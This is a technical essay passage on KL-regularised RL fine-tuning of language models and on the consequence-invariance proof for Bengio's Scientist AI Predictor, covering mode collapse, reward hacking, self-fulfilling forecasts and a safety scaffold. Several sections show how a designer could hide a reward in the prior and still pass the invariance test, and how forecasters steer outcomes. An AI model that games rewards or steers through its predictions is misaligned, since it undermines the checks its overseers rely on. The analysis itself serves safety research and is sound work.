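With a reward of 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, π* approaches the original model conditioned on being right as β goes to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model. On-policy training cannot target it directly, because a language model gives every text some probability, including wrong ones, so its reverse KL divergence from the filtered model is infinite. Developers can only approach the limit by lowering β. The odds of a right output under π* are exp(1/β) times the odds under the original model. If the original model is right 10% of the time, π* at β = 0.23 is right 90% of the time.

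Lowering β causes problems if the network cannot represent these targets. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the original model generates a valid one about 35% of the time. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every quantity exactly.

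| β | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 and 222 (97% together) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

Such a model can match its first and last tokens simply by repeating one token, though it could also learn to write another valid sequence, such as 010, every time. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that aren't repetitions of one token, but after training, the model produces none of them.

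Dymetman recommends divergences closer to forward KL, which reward coverage. But in this experiment, the best model by forward KL produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, barely more often than before training. A developer who needs right answers might reasonably prefer the repetitive model.

A richer network does not fully solve the problem. When Dymetman let the network see both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model, but ordinary gradient ascent still collapsed at small β. Starting training from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

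Dymetman presents the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction. Success over many attempts provides a simple check on whether a real run has reached its target. At the exact target for right-or-wrong rewards, every prompt's chance of a right answer is at least as high as before training, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds cannot fall. (This argument is not in Dymetman's paper.) Yet Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe frequent falls in multi-attempt success after such training, even as single-attempt accuracy improves. A fall on the training prompts means the model has missed the posterior, while a fall on new prompts could also reflect poor generalization.

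### Penalties that do something else

Developers can't compute the KL penalty exactly for long texts, so they estimate it from the tokens the model writes. Let ρ be a token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the current one. Two estimates are common:

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimates average to the reverse KL divergence, because ρ averages to one over the model's own tokens. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. But an estimate with the right average can still push training in the wrong direction. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each sample and which samples appear. Adding the estimate to the reward captures only the effect on which samples appear, while adding it to the training loss captures only the effect on each sample's estimate.

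In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the average effect of each combination, then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems.

| Estimate and place | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or total collapse |
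| K3 in the loss | A forward-KL penalty on each token | Stable |

If a developer puts K1 in the loss with β = 0.1, the model on average maximizes reward with no prior, although the developer may believe it is matching a posterior.

K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular, and its optimum is different. GX-Chen and colleagues show that penalizing KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0) leads to

π(x) = β π0(x) / ( Λ − r(x) )

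where Λ is the number that makes the total one. For the three outputs of the first section at β = 1, this formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If each reply were a single token, K3 in the loss would lead to exactly these numbers.

In the new formula, raising A's reward changes Λ, which changes the odds between B and C. In Bayesian updating, changing the likelihood of A doesn't affect those odds, so the formula isn't equivalent to Bayes' rule. The Bayesian reading of RLHF is therefore at best an approximation for one of the most widely used training recipes.

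The intended penalty also worked better in practice. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain from using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Both models gained on both subjects, but the subject with the larger gain differed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that a reverse-KL penalty beat a forward one on mathematics with a smaller model.

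Large training runs often add a further mismatch by learning from outputs that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. None of the four combinations then gives the correct gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses what weights each kind of penalty needs in this setting. Even uncorrected penalties can help. When Shah and colleagues trained on such outputs, the two stable combinations steadied training that was unstable with no penalty.

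### Training with β = 0

Some developers leave the penalty out on purpose. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls this one of the common approaches for tasks with checkable answers, and cites three large-scale projects that drop the penalty and three that keep it, including DeepSeek-R1. Hwang and colleagues describe the penalty as usual for agents built on language models. Both practices are clearly current, but these papers do not count how many runs follow each. Interest in the penalty has been greatest where the reward is a fallible judgment of quality. *SAGE*, a 2026 paper on exploration in reasoning models, warns that removing the penalty can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward.

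At β = 0, every distribution over the highest-reward answers is equally good, and the original model disappears from the objective. It still matters as the place where training starts. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealized learner that adjusts one score per answer. If p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward, then the log-odds of answer i over answer j change at the rate

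p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Two right answers have the same a, but the more probable one gets the larger update. Suppose a model starts with 30% probability on one right answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. Solving these equations (a calculation not in their paper) gives a split between the right answers of about 82% to 17% when errors have fallen to 1%, and about 97% to 3% when they have fallen to one in 10,000. Under a posterior, the ratio would have stayed at three to two throughout.

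Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they say that this collapse occurs regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties. Either term changes the objective, and with any β above zero the optimum keeps both answers in proportion. Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the batch, which makes the stable policy sample outcomes in proportion to reward, as in a GFlowNet. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, the distance from that target was 0.003 with their method and 0.028 with GRPO.

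Without a penalty, the result still depends on the original model, but no longer through Bayes' rule. It also depends on the step size, the order of the data and when training stops.

Training on a task reward does more than sharpen the original model, that is, make its likely outputs even more likely. Mittal and colleagues tested sharpening alone by training models to maximize the original model's own probability for each output. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.5% on a mathematics test, then fell to 19.6% as training drifted toward short outputs. Rewarding correct answers gave 66.9%, and on harder competition problems the task reward beat every form of sharpening they tested. When β = 0, nothing in the objective limits how far the reward can move the model from the original.

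### Selecting instead of training

Hwang and colleagues' Agentic Monte Carlo, which copies strong trajectories and drops weak ones, gets near the posterior with the language model frozen. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from distributions over sequences. Each trajectory has a weight, and after a step the program multiplies it by

exp( V(new state) − V(old state) + r(old state)/β )

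where V is the soft value under exact conditioning, with rewards divided by β. At chosen moments the program redraws the set of trajectories in proportion to their weights. As the number of trajectories grows, the weighted set approaches π*.

To obtain V, Hwang and colleagues let the frozen model attempt training tasks, recorded the rewards, and trained a smaller network to predict future reward from the current state. They then ran 15 trajectories per task and kept the one with the highest reward. The scores below compare this method with a single attempt and with the best of 15 independent attempts.

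| Task and model | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Crafting, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Crafting, GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Much of the gain comes from trying 15 times. Where the model was already strong, selection along the way made results worse, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value network discarded attempts that would have succeeded. Keeping the highest-reward trajectory also adds a maximizing step to the posterior sampling, so these scores don't measure how well the method matches π*.

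The method also requires copying half-finished attempts. This is possible in a simulator, but when an agent has bought something on a real website, discarding the trajectory doesn't undo the purchase.

### Which consequences get in

In one version of the recommender from the first section, article A brings in the most money and C brings in none. Developers could approach its target on-policy by showing readers articles, counting the money and updating the model. They could instead fit a sales predictor to old records, filter the model's suggestions by predicted money and train on what remains. Or they could freeze the model and use the same predictor to select among its suggestions at run time.

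Only the on-policy version requires showing people articles during training. If the predictor is accurate, all three versions have the same target, and all three favour A because of what happens after people read it. With a frozen predictor, the target passes the narrow test of consequence-independence, for the same reason that a frozen reward model did, but it still contains predicted consequences. If readers' habits change and the developers refit the predictor, the target moves just as it would in on-policy training. Changing the route therefore does not by itself remove consequences from the target.

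The route affects which consequences influence the result. Suppose one headline triggers a fault in the payment page that counts each sale twice. On-policy training would reward that headline even if nobody knew about the fault. A predictor fitted to earlier sales would miss the fault, though selecting headlines by its predictions might exploit the predictor's own mistakes instead. Agentic Monte Carlo falls in between, because its language model never changes but its value network learned from the results of attempts in the simulator.

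On-policy training doesn't always involve the consequences of the model's answers, either. A fault-finder could propose a fault, receive the log-likelihood of the recorded test reading as its reward, and update, all before any owner hears the answer. With the right penalty, its target is the factual posterior. But if the network can't represent that posterior, several distributions it can represent may be equally close to it, like the models that nearly always write 11 or 22. A proof that the target doesn't depend on consequences would then not establish what determines which of these distributions training reaches.

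## Is a Bayesian posterior over facts blind to consequences, and does the proof extend to rewards?

The fault-finder is indifferent to the consequences of its reports because its test reading is already on record and nothing it reports can change that evidence. This argument is informal, but Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the result for a much larger system, the Scientist AI Predictor. The proof takes a few lines and works for any prior. It fails for most rewards at the step that requires the evidence to lie in the past.

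### The Predictor

The Predictor takes a statement, possibly with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but of which words come next, and it can give a false statement a high probability because people often write things that are false.

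For a model to learn about truth from text, developers have to separate what happened from what somebody said. LawZero calls this step contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records the fact that the page made this claim, and the shape of the Earth is an unobserved variable for the Predictor to infer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that flooding the internet with flat-Earth text would then mainly teach the system about the people who write it. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization has to achieve but give no algorithm for it.

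The hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on other variables and on random noise. The prior, P0, gives every causal model some probability and is meant to favour short ones. The training target is the posterior P0(· | D), where D is the dataset, and the training objective must have this posterior as its only minimum. D stays fixed throughout a training run. If developers observe what the Predictor's answers led to, they may add those observations to the dataset as ordinary records for a later run.

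Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, determines which answers to release. It first queries the Predictor for how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers specified, compared with releasing nothing. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. The Scaffold is therefore sensitive to consequences by design, and the proof covers only the Predictor.

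### What training may not use

LawZero uses the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil to show the danger of rewarding forecasts for coming true. The player could forecast that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then play badly to make the forecast accurate.

To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues impose Requirement 3.36, the rule from the first section against rewarding or selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The requirement also covers the update rule, and it applies whether those effects are realized, predicted or desired.

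Bengio and colleagues suggest satisfying the requirement by splitting the training loss in two. The first part trains the beliefs that explain the records. The second trains predictions about the future. These predictions use the beliefs, but the program blocks the gradient from flowing back into the beliefs, so a prediction can't change the explanation of the past. They have not yet analysed whether this design also meets their formal requirement.

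Requirement 3.36 is a rule about training code, but Bengio and colleagues also wanted to define what it would mean for a predictor's *answers* to contain a preference. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. The formal test is whether the answers treat outcomes alike when outcomes that are otherwise equal are swapped.

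### Relabelling the future

Here, a world is a complete description of everything that happens. Bengio and colleagues divide its variables into past and future. The past contains the records, everything that could have caused them, and the causal models. The future contains everything else, including the answers the system releases.

A relabelling, written σ, rearranges the possible worlds one-to-one. It must leave every past variable unchanged, and it must leave the prior probability of every event unchanged. If y is an event, σy is the event made up of the relabelled worlds. Write Q(y | x) for the probability that a predictor gives to y in context x. (This Q is unrelated to the value function in the section on control.) The predictor is *consequence-invariant* if

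Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every relabelling and every pair of queries that it can answer.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and a large bet depends on the result. One relabelling swaps heads and tails, along with their consequences, so an invariant predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. If the coin is biased, heads and tails are not equally probable given the past, so no relabelling can swap them, and the predictor can favour heads.

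The framework always allows many relabellings because it represents chance as independent fair coin flips, and reversing any chosen set of future flips leaves the prior unchanged. However, an invariant predictor can still be inaccurate, for example if it answers 0.5 to every question.

### The proof

The posterior's answer to a relabelled query is

P0(σy | σx, D) = P0(σy and σx and D) / P0(σx and D)

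The dataset lies in the past, which relabelling doesn't touch, so σD is the same event as D:

= P0(σy and σx and σD) / P0(σx and σD)

Relabelling preserves the prior probability of every event, so we can remove σ throughout:

= P0(y and x and D) / P0(x and D) = P0(y | x, D)

The two queries have the same answer, so the posterior is consequence-invariant. The proof uses only one property of the evidence, that relabelling does not change it, so it would also work if the records were wrong or irrelevant.

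Now replace D with any evidence E. (This generalization is not in their paper.) Undoing the relabelling in every event gives

P0(σy | σx, E) = P0(y | x, σ⁻¹E)

The relabelled query gets the answer that the original query would have got if the evidence had been σ⁻¹E instead of E. If relabelling leaves E in place, no answers change. If it moves E by more than a difference of probability zero, the answer to at least one query changes. One such query is the probability of σ⁻¹E with no extra context. This probability is below 1, but the relabelled query is the probability of E, which is 1 because E is the evidence. So a posterior is invariant exactly when every relabelling leaves its evidence in place, apart from differences of probability zero.

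A reward enters as evidence through the optimality variable, which is more probable in some worlds than in others. The reward-tilted target multiplies the probability of each world ω, given the records, by exp(r(ω)/β). The same reasoning shows that this target is invariant exactly when

r(σω) = r(ω)

for every relabelling and essentially every world. The reward must be equal in any two worlds that a relabelling exchanges.

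The proof extends to rewards that only measure how well a hypothesis explains existing records, but not to rewards for results. The fault-finder's reward, the log-likelihood of a recorded test reading, passes because it depends only on the fault and the reading, which are both in the past. A reward that depends on what happens after the answer fails if some relabelling swaps a high-reward future with a low-reward one.

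Invariance is stricter than consequence-independence in one way, because the system's own outputs count as future variables. Suppose a system outputs text, and its prior makes a misspelt reply and a correct one equally probable. A relabelling could swap them, so a penalty for spelling mistakes would break invariance, even though no reader's reaction affects the penalty. One round of RLHF with a frozen reward model would fail for the same reason. The formal test therefore excludes RLHF whether or not predicted effects on readers count as consequences. But it also excludes harmless rewards, so failing it doesn't show that a system steers.

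### One step of a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate invariance with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The system forecasts the probability of "up", and its forecast influences the result. If the forecast is q, the number moves up with probability q, except that forecasts below 1/4 act like 1/4 and forecasts above 3/4 act like 3/4. Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore makes itself correct. (The formula in the paper has an inequality reversed, which would make "up" happen with probability 1 − q at these forecasts. The version here matches the paper's description.)

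Under the prior, all forecasts from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The relevant relabelling swaps "up" with "down" and q with 1 − q. It preserves the prior because the noise and the distribution of forecasts are both symmetric.

What happens to one step when we add a reward is not in their paper, but it is easy to calculate. Given past data alone, no record favours one forecast over another, so all forecasts remain equally likely and "up" has probability 1/2. Now add an optimality variable with reward 0 for "up" and −2 for "down", at β = 1. If c(q) is the probability of "up" after forecast q, the step is optimal with probability

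c(q) + (1 − c(q)) exp(−2)

This is 0.784 for forecasts above 3/4 and 0.352 for forecasts below 1/4. By Bayes' rule, high forecasts become about 2.2 times as likely as low ones:

| Evidence | Forecast below 1/4 | Between 1/4 and 3/4 | Above 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data alone | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Past data and a reward for "up" | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Past data and a reward for "down" | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

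The mirror leaves the first row unchanged and swaps the other two. All three rows are posteriors with the same prior and the same records, but in the last two the forecast favors whichever result is rewarded.

The factor of 2.2 comes from exact conditioning, under which it can never exceed 3 at any temperature, because a low forecast followed by a lucky step also counts as a success. A real policy must hold the dynamics fixed, and then the factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A system trained this way at a low temperature would almost always issue the forecast that pushes the number up the most.

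Over many steps, invariance limits steering in a way that Bengio and colleagues work out. Let b(z) be the forecast at position z minus 1/2, so that a positive b pushes the number up. Mirror symmetry requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

An invariant predictor cannot steer the number toward 5 from every starting point, because it would have to push the number up at both 2 and −2, which breaks this rule.

This argument assumes that the prior gives mirror-image forecasts equal probability. A second version of the example avoids that assumption by placing the positions on a circle and shifting the starting position by a random amount after deployment. Changing the shift relabels only the noise, not the forecasts, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the number toward any particular position.

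### Putting the reward in the prior

The proof works for any prior, including one that contains a reward. Define a new prior by

P0′(ω) = P0(ω) exp(r(ω)/β) / Z

Conditioning P0′ on the records gives the reward-tilted target, because we can multiply by the reward factor before or after conditioning and get the same result. The evidence now consists only of past data, so the proof applies unchanged. The target that failed the test earlier is therefore consequence-invariant relative to its new prior. The relabellings are different, because they now exchange futures that are equally probable after the reward is included. In the random walk, they no longer include the mirror.

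An example from Fornasiere and colleagues shows how ordinary such a change can be. They say that a classifier trained with log-likelihood has no goal, whereas one that puts double weight on one class has a preference. But doubling the weight has the same effect on the optimum as doubling the prior odds of that class. If the ordinary classifier reports a probability of 1/3 for that class, the weighted one reports 1/2. Someone who calls the doubled odds the prior can truthfully describe the weighted classifier as an unbiased Bayesian.

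Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the prior, writing that invariance provides neutrality only "up to the evenness of the prior". In a footnote to the random walk, they add that if the prior put all its weight on a single self-confirming forecast, the posterior would too, and it would still be invariant. They conclude that any definition of invariance the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

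Any protection against a hidden reward must therefore come from the assumptions about the prior. How much these assumptions block depends on where a designer puts the reward. (The rest of this analysis is not in their paper.)

A designer who put it in the chances of future events would violate the framework's requirement that noise variables be independent and uniform. In the random walk, the new prior makes "up" happen 88% of the time after a forecast of 1/2, which fair, independent coins cannot do.

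A reward could also enter as a change in the laws of the world, so that markets obey one rule in the records and a more convenient one after deployment. Under Requirement 3.32 of the paper, every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable, which rules out a simple switch. It doesn't obviously rule out a single rule with a clause that no past event has triggered, like the "after event E" clauses that Cohen and colleagues used in their proof about imitation. As in that proof, only the clause's length makes such a rule less probable.

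The noise assumption also allows a designer to make some forecasts more probable than others while leaving every coin fair. These uneven probabilities still affect questions about which forecast the system will release, but not questions that set the forecast by intervention, because those don't depend on how probable the forecast was.

The prior over causal models is the part most exposed to changes that the invariance test cannot detect. Causal models count as part of the past, so relabelling never changes them. A designer can multiply each model's prior probability by any positive factor while keeping the noise independent, the mechanisms shared and the set of relabellings unchanged.

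The health ministry in the earlier example wants to know whether publishing a warning would cause a drug shortage. Suppose there are two causal models, one in which warnings cause panic buying and one in which they don't. They have equal prior probability, and the records are four times as likely under the panic model, so the posterior probability of panic is 80%. A designer who would like the ministry to publish adds a reward of 2 to the no-panic model, which multiplies its prior odds by about 7.4. The posterior probability of panic falls to 35%. The resulting predictor is still consequence-invariant, because it is fitted to a fixed dataset and nothing in its training measures what the ministry does with the answer.

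Strong evidence limits the damage. If the records had favoured panic by a thousand to one, the same tilt would have left its probability above 99%. But a tilt has its full effect on questions the records leave open, which people often ask forecasters.

The argument still requires a neutral prior. Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be broad and suggest favouring models with short descriptions. This makes it harder to favour a model for its effects, but description length depends on the language used, and a designer can choose a language in which a favoured model is short. The designer also decides which records to collect. The proof takes the prior and the data as given, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately engineered priors and datasets from its scope. To know whether a factual posterior is disinterested, one therefore has to examine how people chose its prior and data.

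### What the symmetry leaves open

Even with a neutral prior, some kinds of steering satisfy the definition. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor may push the number in the random walk back toward 0 from both sides, because the mirror leaves 0 in place. A predictor that pushes the number away from 0 on both sides also satisfies the definition. Mirror symmetry prevents a predictor from always steering toward 5 rather than −5, but it allows steering toward the middle or the extremes.

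The protection also depends on how many relabellings map a harmful event to other events that the query language can express. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this, and I think the gap matters more than the problem of fixed targets. The mirror image of "the number reaches 5" is easy to state. But for a harm such as people losing the ability to shut a system down, an equally probable alternative may be an arbitrary collection of futures that no short statement describes. The definition would then compare the harm with an event that no query can express, so it would barely limit the answers.

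The formal definition also differs from the rule about training code. A trained network makes uneven errors, and a randomly initialized one almost certainly isn't invariant, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance of the training process rather than of every predictor that appears during training. The objective must give a predictor and its relabelled version the same score, and the updates must treat the two alike.

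Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective which rewards results would break this formal requirement. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective scores the first higher because it brings about a favoured outcome. If we relabel the future to swap the favoured and unfavoured outcomes, the objective should now score the second higher. But an invariant objective would have to keep its original ranking, which is a contradiction. They present this as an informal argument covering one standard kind of violation. They leave the exact relation between the two requirements to future work, so we don't know whether training code without an explicit reward for results is also formally invariant.

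Invariance is also hard to test from the outside. To find a violation, a tester must find a relabelling that moves the relevant events, then show that the predictor treats the original and relabelled versions differently.

### Before training reaches the posterior

The proof applies to the posterior, which is the target of training. As the previous section showed, training may not reach it, and the resulting network could be dangerous even if the posterior is safe.

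Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the Scaffold's safety check would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with releasing nothing. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss, and prove that at every training step

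probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers initialize networks at random. C limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The bound is easy to prove once one assumes that such a C exists. It is harder to determine whether the product is small. Consequence-invariance is relevant to C because, if no training signal depends on the consequences of answers, training cannot directly search for dangerous Predictors. It can concentrate on them only by accident, if they correlate with features that do affect the loss.

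For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor is the safety check for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 mistaken approvals, the total is 10,000. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

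The tiny figure depends on the mistakes being independent. If a single flaw, such as an inability to recognize gradual psychological harm, caused all 10,000 mistakes and one Predictor in 100 had it, the share would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. They also say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They propose testing the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

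The paper offers a fallback for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the deployed system would then be as safe as the posterior behind the same safety check. This requires training to converge. It also requires the posterior to be safe in use, which the paper lists as a separate assumption because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. The guarantee measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, so it covers only dangers that can be anticipated from the records.

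### The chess classifier

A commenter on a forum post about the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected that it distinguishes too sharply between predictors and agents. The proposal contrasts a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained on log-likelihood, which has no goal. But one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If someone then plays the top-rated move every turn, the classifier plays chess, even though the network is unchanged and people have only started treating its labels as moves.

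According to the best reply in the discussion, powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. The outputs therefore have to change with what people intend to do in response. An oracle (a system that only answers questions) is instead supposed to choose its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people do next.

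Suppose the owner in the chess example instead plays the *lowest*-rated move every turn. A system trained to win under this arrangement would learn to give good moves low ratings. A classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled moves would rate moves as before and lose. Its target doesn't depend on how people use its ratings, although those ratings can still help someone win.

The reply does not cover self-fulfilling predictions, whose truth depends on how people respond to them. If several answers would each come true if given, something has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) warns that a capable system could exploit this choice. In LawZero's design, the Scaffold makes the choice, not the Predictor.

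I think the reply defends the classifier but not the combination of the classifier and the rule "play the top-rated move". That combination does steer toward winning. Bengio and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper, saying that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't. Another participant in the discussion gave the practical example of someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and installs whatever it answers.

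The defence also assumes the labels come from a fixed collection of games. If the developers kept relabelling moves according to who won the games the classifier itself played, its ratings would depend on whether the owner plays the highest-rated move or the lowest.

The same commenter also argued that several world models might fit the data equally well but answer our questions differently, so a very capable system could choose the one whose answers it preferred without anyone noticing. An exact posterior prevents this because it averages over the models. If two equally supported theories give an event probabilities of 90% and 10%, the posterior gives it 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the intended system as one that stays uncertain and has no drive to resolve the ambiguity by intervening in the world. Before training reaches the posterior, though, the network's answer could be closer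 to either theory's.

The two sides agreed on more than the chess example suggests. The defender described a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system trained on a company's stock price over several years, with constant feedback from the world. At the other is a system whose training signal depends only on its outputs, not on what they cause. The critic accepted that moving toward the second end probably reduces agency, but expected the proposed safeguards to fail at superhuman capability. A third participant added that a less agentic method might need more computation to reach the same ability, and that the extra computation could bring some agency back. That participant was unsure whether anyone could work out the net effect without experiments.

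## What happens when the system's output changes what it is predicting?

The fault-finder could not change its test reading, and the invariance proof also depends on records that no answer can alter. But many useful forecasts can affect what they predict. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can start one. In such cases, a system may mistakenly treat its own output as evidence about facts it did not influence, and training may favour outputs that make the future easier to predict.

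### Mistaking an output for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first mistake with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but it never learns how the expert knew. As a predictor, it works perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens a box, it correctly predicts a prize.

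Now let the model choose the box. It picks one at random, and its choice enters the history as though the expert had made it. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. Conditioning on the choice gives

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

because in the records the opened box always held the prize. The model predicts a prize with certainty and finds a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

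The repair is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, because the season affects how long it runs. Someone who switches it on for ten minutes learns nothing about the season. In the formula, an intervention removes the factor that describes how the variable normally gets its value, so θ keeps its prior probability:

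P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

This calculation requires knowing what causes what. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player had just chosen, the records would look the same, but the right answer would be 1.

The mistake gets worse when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues also modelled a noisy expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three 20-round runs they show. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

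If the model counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this machine is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Getting no payout multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so a losing pull doubles the odds overall. If the model treats its pull as an intervention, only the second factor applies, and the odds fall to a third of their previous value.

Language models face the same problem because their own words enter the conversation in the same form as the user's. If their text enters the next training set unmarked, retraining confirms its biases. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the data already reveals the hidden facts. They attribute failures of conditioning on a desired goal to the same problem. These failures are in addition to the optimism about luck that even exact conditioning produces.

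### Forecasts that make themselves true

Treating an output as an intervention stops it from changing beliefs about the past, but the output can still change the future. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper publishes the probability q that a bank will suffer a run. If q is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and a run has probability 0.2. Otherwise, many withdraw their money and a run has probability 0.99. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people react to it. The only self-consistent forecasts here are 0.2 and 0.99.

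Suppose the newspaper grades forecasters by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The expected scores are

forecast 0.2: 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8 ≈ −0.50

forecast 0.99: 0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log 0.01 ≈ −0.06

Both forecasts are honest, but announcing the run scores much better. If developers keep the version of a system with the best realized scores, they will keep the one that causes bank runs. A self-consistent forecast of 0.01 would have scored just as well as 0.99, because forecasts score better when the outcome is more predictable, whether or not there is a run.

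In this example, the winning forecast is at least accurate, but that is not true in general. The log score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest report maximizes the expected score, but this guarantee assumes that the report cannot affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where it can.

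Suppose a forecast of 80% produces a true probability of 80%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the true probability. Only a forecast of 80% matches the probability it produces. But under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error, the forecast with the best expected score is 90%, which makes the true probability 82%. (The numbers are invented, but the set-up follows their simulations.) A small exaggeration improves the expected score because the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from making the event more certain grows in direct proportion to it.

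Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast and people dampen the forecast's influence instead of amplifying it. They also show that this is the normal case. If the way people respond varies smoothly and is drawn from a reasonably spread-out distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

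For the Brier score with two outcomes, a known bound implies that a forecast can be wrong by at most half its influence on the outcome. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 percentage points. Errors above 5 to 10% were common in simulations, although these used simple linear responses.

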